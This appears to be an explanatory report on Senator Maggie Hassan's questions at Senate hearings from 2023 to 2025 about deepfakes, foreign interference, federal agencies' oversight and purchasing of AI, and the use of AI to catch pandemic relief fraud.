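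Hawley and the law professor Paul Ohm discussed making AI developers pay for the damage their systems cause. Murdick had raised software liability in 2023, when Hassan asked the witnesses for final thoughts. He said it could change how companies build and release their products, but she did not pursue it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined Hawley's invitation to testify, so the senators could not ask the company what liability it would accept.

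### Deepfakes and Romney's objection

When Hassan asked about non-state groups in 2023, Allen pointed to deepfakes. He said he could use free software on his laptop to make one that looked better than the effects in Hollywood films that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars 20 years earlier. His organization at the Defense Department had worked on detecting deepfakes, but the tools for making them were improving faster than the tools for detecting them.

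Allen's main example was the fake video in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his forces to surrender. He called it clumsy but drew "almost no comfort" from that, because he expected both the tools and the people using them to improve. He also recalled the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, which he misdated to 2015. During the coup attempt, the Turkish president urged people into the streets in a phone video call shown on live television, which Allen considered the turning point. That video was real, but Allen argued that a convincing fake at a similar moment could change the outcome of a crisis, even if experts exposed it the next day.

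Allen proposed that the government require the makers of deepfake software to build in marks that technical analysis could detect. A camera can pick up the slight flush in a person's face with each heartbeat, which viewers can't see. If the law barred software from imitating the flush, filmmakers could still produce realistic scenes, but a computer could identify them as fake. He offered this as an illustration and did not claim it was perfect.

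Romney interrupted to say that American companies might comply, but that within a few years China, Russia and Iran would have their own software, and nobody could stop them from "putting a flush on the face". Allen fully agreed. He said the marks would hinder people with little technical skill, such as amateur criminals, while placing almost no burden on film studios or researchers. Countering foreign intelligence services would require more sophisticated measures, which he did not describe.

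Hassan had asked about non-state groups. Allen talked mostly about Russia and China, though his remedy was more relevant to her question than his examples were. She then asked the next witness about non-state groups again. When she returned to foreign states later in the hearing, she asked about export controls, not propaganda. The hearing therefore produced a partial answer to amateur deepfakes and almost nothing on the state-run influence operations that worried Romney.

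Even the partial answer has a weakness that neither senator raised. Allen said he was qualified to download deepfake software but not to write it, and he assumed that many wrongdoers were in the same position. But with free software, one skilled programmer can remove the mark and publish the altered version for everyone else to download. The heartbeat example is also less convincing now. In 2025, researchers in Berlin reported that high-quality deepfakes can carry over the pulse of the person in the original video, so a detector that only looks for a heartbeat could accept them as real.

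California adopted the broader idea in 2024 with a law that requires the largest providers of generative AI to put hidden marks in the images, video and sound their systems create. The marks can help a newsroom check a suspicious clip that came from a popular service. A missing mark proves very little, because a foreign agency would use software that doesn't add one.

### Foreign interference at the annual threat hearings

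The committee's annual hearing on threats to the homeland, where the FBI director and the Secretary of Homeland Security usually testify, was the obvious place to continue Romney's argument. *Senator Hassan Presses FBI Director on Agency’s Efforts to Combat Opioid Trafficking*, from Hassan's office, describes an earlier one of these hearings, at which she asked Wray about drug sales on the dark web and about ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment.

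There is no sign that Hassan asked Mayorkas or Wray about generative AI and foreign interference. Her spoken questions to them on October 31, 2023, six weeks after Allen's testimony, were on other subjects, though she left some questions for Mayorkas to answer in writing.

The next year Hassan had no chance to question Mayorkas and Wray in public, because they declined to testify in open session in November 2024, shortly after the presidential election. The New American, a conservative magazine, quotes Peters's complaint that their choice "robs the American people of critical information". Lankford said the officials had already asked to postpone the hearing from September. A September hearing would have let senators ask about foreign deepfakes before the election.

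In a written statement published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the FBI said generative AI had made it easier for foreign adversaries to create fake accounts and media. Less sophisticated adversaries could do more, and sophisticated ones could work faster and on a larger scale. A senator could have asked Wray which countries had moved from one group to the other, or how quickly the FBI would tell the public about a fake video in the last days of a campaign.

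At the 2025 nomination hearings, Republicans on the committee were more concerned that the government would suppress Americans' speech in the name of fighting disinformation. Paul wanted the renewed information-sharing law to forbid this, and Cairncross had no objection. Hawley got Plankey to promise that CISA would not censor Americans or try to decide what was true on social media. An agency can keep that promise and still tell voters that a video came from a foreign intelligence service, but it needs rules for doing so. Hassan did not ask Plankey about such rules in her round of questions. According to The Record, Noem had already cut CISA's election security programs by then.

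## Questions on federal agencies' use of AI and on fraud against government programs

In 2023, Hassan repeatedly asked who in the government was responsible for federal agencies' own use of AI. On March 8 she asked Jason Matheny, RAND's president, how agencies could coordinate their AI research and projects. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's transcript, he wanted them to share tools instead of duplicating one another's work. He suggested that they apply the same standards when buying AI, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology create common ways to test it. She also asked how AI could improve intelligence analysis. Matheny thought it would help most with publicly available images and text, because there was now more of this material than analysts could review by hand.

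Matheny did not say who would get the agencies to cooperate. A small White House office already had much of that job, but it had no director.

### The vacancy at the National AI Initiative Office

A law enacted in January 2021 provided for the National AI Initiative Office, which is part of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The office supports the committee through which agencies coordinate AI research, serves as a contact point for outsiders, and encourages agencies to adopt what the research produces. It cannot give departments orders, so its influence depends heavily on having a director whom other officials take seriously. Lynne Parker, the first director, left in August 2022.

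Hassan began her questions on May 16, 2023, by asking Parker about the vacancy, which had lasted nine months. Parker said it was imperative to fill the post so that someone could respond to concerns about AI and start new initiatives. Manchester Ink Link quotes her as saying the "leadership vacuum has contributed to a number of challenges" in carrying out good existing policies.

A former director is likely to think the job important, and neither local account of the exchange names a policy that had stalled. Hassan could have asked Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor on the same panel, for an example, since the introduction to his published testimony, Ho (2023), lists him as a member of the expert commission that advised the office. The head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, who appoints the director without Senate confirmation, could have explained the delay but was not a witness.

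Later in the round, Hassan said that the law on a national AI strategy did not require a focus on safeguards against harmful uses, and asked whether Congress could add one. Akin Gump's *Summary of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law* (2023), a set of law-firm memos that also covers this hearing, paraphrases Parker as recommending a chief AI officer for each agency and a council of these officers under the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. This addressed who should manage the safeguards but not what they should be. When Hassan also asked her to assess the government's work on deepfakes, Parker recommended watermarks, a remedy much like the one Romney would question in September.

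Parker returned to the subject when Peters asked the witnesses for their top legislative priority. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Witnesses Call For AI Transparency* quotes her complaint about "a lack of leadership and prioritization on these topics".

Parker largely got what she had recommended. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and a budget office memo of March 2024 required both the chief AI officers and the council. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 but kept both requirements. Hassan's question had little to do with this outcome, since Ho had also recommended chief AI officers and Peters soon introduced a bill to create them. Parker returned to the White House science office as its principal deputy director for part of 2025. It is unclear who, if anyone, directs the National AI Initiative Office in late 2026, but a vacancy would matter less now that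 each major agency has its own AI official.

### GAO's advice to agencies

Hassan told Taka Ariga, GAO's chief data scientist, that researchers feared AI could give dangerous information to bad actors or act against its designers' intentions. She asked what the government could do to support or coordinate research on making AI safer. According to Akin Gump's paraphrase, Ariga replied that GAO's framework set out practices for agencies, such as considering whether a particular use needs AI.

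This was sensible advice for helping agencies avoid a chatbot's mistakes, but an agency's decision not to use a chatbot will not stop a terrorist from using one. That September, Hassan put the research question to witnesses who were better placed to answer it.

Ariga's answer was more useful to an agency buying or running AI. GAO's framework, published in June 2021, covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. In practice, an agency should decide who is responsible for a system, find out where its data came from, test whether it does the intended job, and keep checking it in use.

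Another witness, Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, described what can happen without such checks. Idaho's Medicaid program used an automated system to cut services for people with disabilities and called the method a trade secret. After a lawsuit, it turned out to be an Excel spreadsheet built on corrupt data. A court ruled the system unconstitutional, but a decade later Eppink was still litigating. The harm did not require advanced AI, and a basic check of the data might have caught the problem.

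Ariga told Peters that GAO was already using the framework in several audits. He said agencies still needed guidance for their own fields, policies on privacy, and staff with the skills to apply it all.

GAO's later audits show partial progress. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that 15 of the lists were incomplete or inaccurate. An agency that doesn't know where it already uses AI will struggle to judge whether it needs it. In February 2024 GAO used 11 practices from the framework to assess a CISA tool that looks for personal information in cyber threat reports. The Department of Homeland Security had fully adopted four of the practices and partly adopted five. The two it had not adopted were documenting where the tool's data came from and assessing whether the data was reliable, which were also the weak points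 in Idaho.

Meanwhile, the number of AI systems to check was growing quickly. Listed uses of generative AI had risen from 32 to 282 in a year at 11 agencies that GAO reviewed in 2025.

### Buying AI

Peters said at the September 14, 2023, hearing that agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from companies. The safeguards for those tools depend largely on the contract. Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University told the Senate Homeland Security Committee that agencies often sought to buy AI without defining the problem or asking whether AI was the right tool for it.

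William Roberts agreed that a program like FedRAMP could help evaluate the safety of AI products. His reason was that security requirements had caused trouble for his own projects, and he wanted to make approval easier for developers. Hassan did not examine this reason. She wanted a single set of standards and a central office to apply them. A quick central review could satisfy both Roberts and Hassan, but a thorough safety review might well be slow.

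FedRAMP also checks only whether a cloud service protects the government's data, which is narrower than what Hassan asked about. A chatbot can pass that check and still tell a veteran the wrong rule about a benefit. In August 2025 the program began prioritizing certain AI services so that agencies could get them sooner, which is closer to what Roberts wanted than to a safety test.

Hassan next asked whether the government's old computer systems would prevent it from adopting AI, or whether AI could help replace them. Roberts did not think old systems would necessarily be a barrier. He said federal buyers needed better training to decide when to retire a system and when to connect AI to it. He also advised agencies to start with small, low-risk projects, such as automating internal business tasks. He did not say whether AI could help replace the old systems.

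Hassan's last question was whether the AI Center of Excellence, which she had helped write into law, could support every agency, especially the small ones. The center is at the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. Roberts called the center a good organization but "a pocket", and said such expertise should be widespread. His answer was candid given Hassan's role in the center, but he offered no plan for spreading the expertise.

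He had already told Blumenthal that after an agency awards a contract, it concentrates on whether the tool works, and planning for responsible use "sometimes takes a backseat". A central review would not fix this problem. Someone at the agency has to keep testing the product, especially if the company keeps changing it.

### Staff and public services

Hassan returned to the shortage of expertise on January 10, 2024, at a hearing on using AI to improve public services. She asked Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, how to develop a workforce that could handle AI. According to Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (2024), Pahlka answered that few people in government understood how services reach the public, and that agencies needed to hire such people faster. In March 2025 the General Services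 Administration instead closed 18F, its in-house team of software and design specialists.

Pahlka had also warned in her opening statement that agencies might apply the safeguards in Biden's executive order to low-risk tools they had used for years. Parker made a similar point in May 2023, when she argued for judging the risk of each use and sparing simple uses from onerous rules. Both were right that paperwork is a burden, but the Idaho spreadsheet was also simple, and it was dangerous because of the decision it controlled.

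Hassan asked Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief innovation officer, how AI could free federal customer service staff to focus on people who need help. Noveck said that her state used it to find correct information for call center workers and to answer easy questions online, so fewer people had to call. Hassan then asked Beth Blauer of Johns Hopkins University what prevented agencies from sharing data. Blauer said that AI made it easier to link sets of data and that governments at all levels should remove barriers to sharing. In Akin Gump's summary, she did not identify those barriers. Hassan had heard about one of them two months earlier, at a hearing on fraud.

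### Pandemic fraud and the missing question about AI

On November 14, 2023, Hassan chaired an Emerging Threats subcommittee hearing on the theft of pandemic relief money. Her opening round of questions did not mention AI. She asked Hannibal Ware, inspector general of the Small Business Administration, what Congress could do differently in the next emergency. He said that the normal controls on loans had been "gutted and removed from the onset", according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Examining Federal COVID-Era Spending and Preventing Future Fraud* (2024). He also wanted agencies to share data to catch fraud before paying, but acknowledged that concerns about privacy law stood in the way.

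In a common scheme, a criminal obtained someone's name, date of birth and Social Security number and applied for a loan or unemployment benefits as that person. Several programs relied on applicants to certify their own eligibility, so the money could go out before anyone checked the details against other records. Some victims found out only when they applied for help themselves.

Michael Horowitz, who chaired the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of federal watchdogs, said applicants had obtained $5.4 billion using more than 69,000 questionable Social Security numbers. His analysts had found the numbers by searching 33 million loan applications and asking the Social Security Administration whether the names and birth dates matched. Matching records would have stopped many of these payments without advanced AI.

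A criminal with stolen personal details can use generative AI to make a convincing image of an identity document or to imitate a face in an online identity check. In November 2024, the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network warned banks that criminals were using AI-made identity documents to get past their checks. Benefits agencies that rely on similar checks have the same weakness. Hassan did not raise this with the four witnesses in her opening round of questions, although they investigated false identities in their work.

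Ware's office estimated that the Small Business Administration paid more than $200 billion in potentially fraudulent pandemic aid, about 17 percent of the total. Romney noted that the agency itself put the figure at $36 billion. Medill on the Hill's *Emerging technologies proposed as solution to preventing pandemic funding fraud* (2023) reports that GAO estimated unemployment insurance fraud during the pandemic at $100 billion to $135 billion.

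These estimates cover all fraud and do not give a share for AI. Generative AI's share was probably very small, because most of the money went out before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. MeriTalk's *Witnesses* gives a more recent figure, $162 billion across the government in 2024, but it does not show AI's share either, because it combines fraud with agencies' payment errors.

### AI as a way to catch fraud

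Hassan has shown more interest in technology as a defense. At the November hearing she asked Rebecca Shea of GAO to explain why stricter checks might not delay relief. Shea did not fully agree, saying that there was always some friction but that a little of it protected honest applicants from identity thieves. Hassan answered that technology could now do some of the checking very quickly.

Ware's testimony suggests a limit to this. His office had used machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, to help sort more than 270,000 complaints to its hotline. This produced more than 104,000 usable leads. Those would take his investigators over 100 years to work through, so faster sorting helps much more before the money goes out than after.

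Hassan linked AI to fraud control more directly outside the Homeland Security Committee. On April 9, 2025, she was the senior Democrat at a Joint Economic Committee hearing on AI and government efficiency. In her opening statement, as quoted by MeriTalk, she said new technology and data tools could help "an investigator identify potential fraud or a caseworker streamline an application process".

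The pandemic watchdogs have since built such a tool. Their AI "fraud prevention engine" was trained on more than 5 million relief applications and can review 20,000 a second, according to Federal News Network's *Pandemic watchdog builds fraud prevention AI engine* (2026). At that speed, it could review the 33 million loan applications in less than half an hour. Shea and Horowitz had both urged Congress to preserve the analysis center that does this kind of work, which was due to close in September 2025. Congress extended the watchdog committee to 2034 in that year's tax and spending law, which Hassan and every other Senate Democrat opposed.

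The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *PRAC Executive Director Testifies* says the engine, a proof of concept, would have flagged potentially tens of billions of dollars in payments if it had been in use in March 2020. But the engine could not have existed then, because it learned from applications filed later. It might also do worse on the new programs and new kinds of fraud that another emergency would bring.

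Some of the flagged payments would also have been legitimate. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency treated its automated system's flags as findings and accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. When the state reviewed more than 22,000 of the cases, it found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong.
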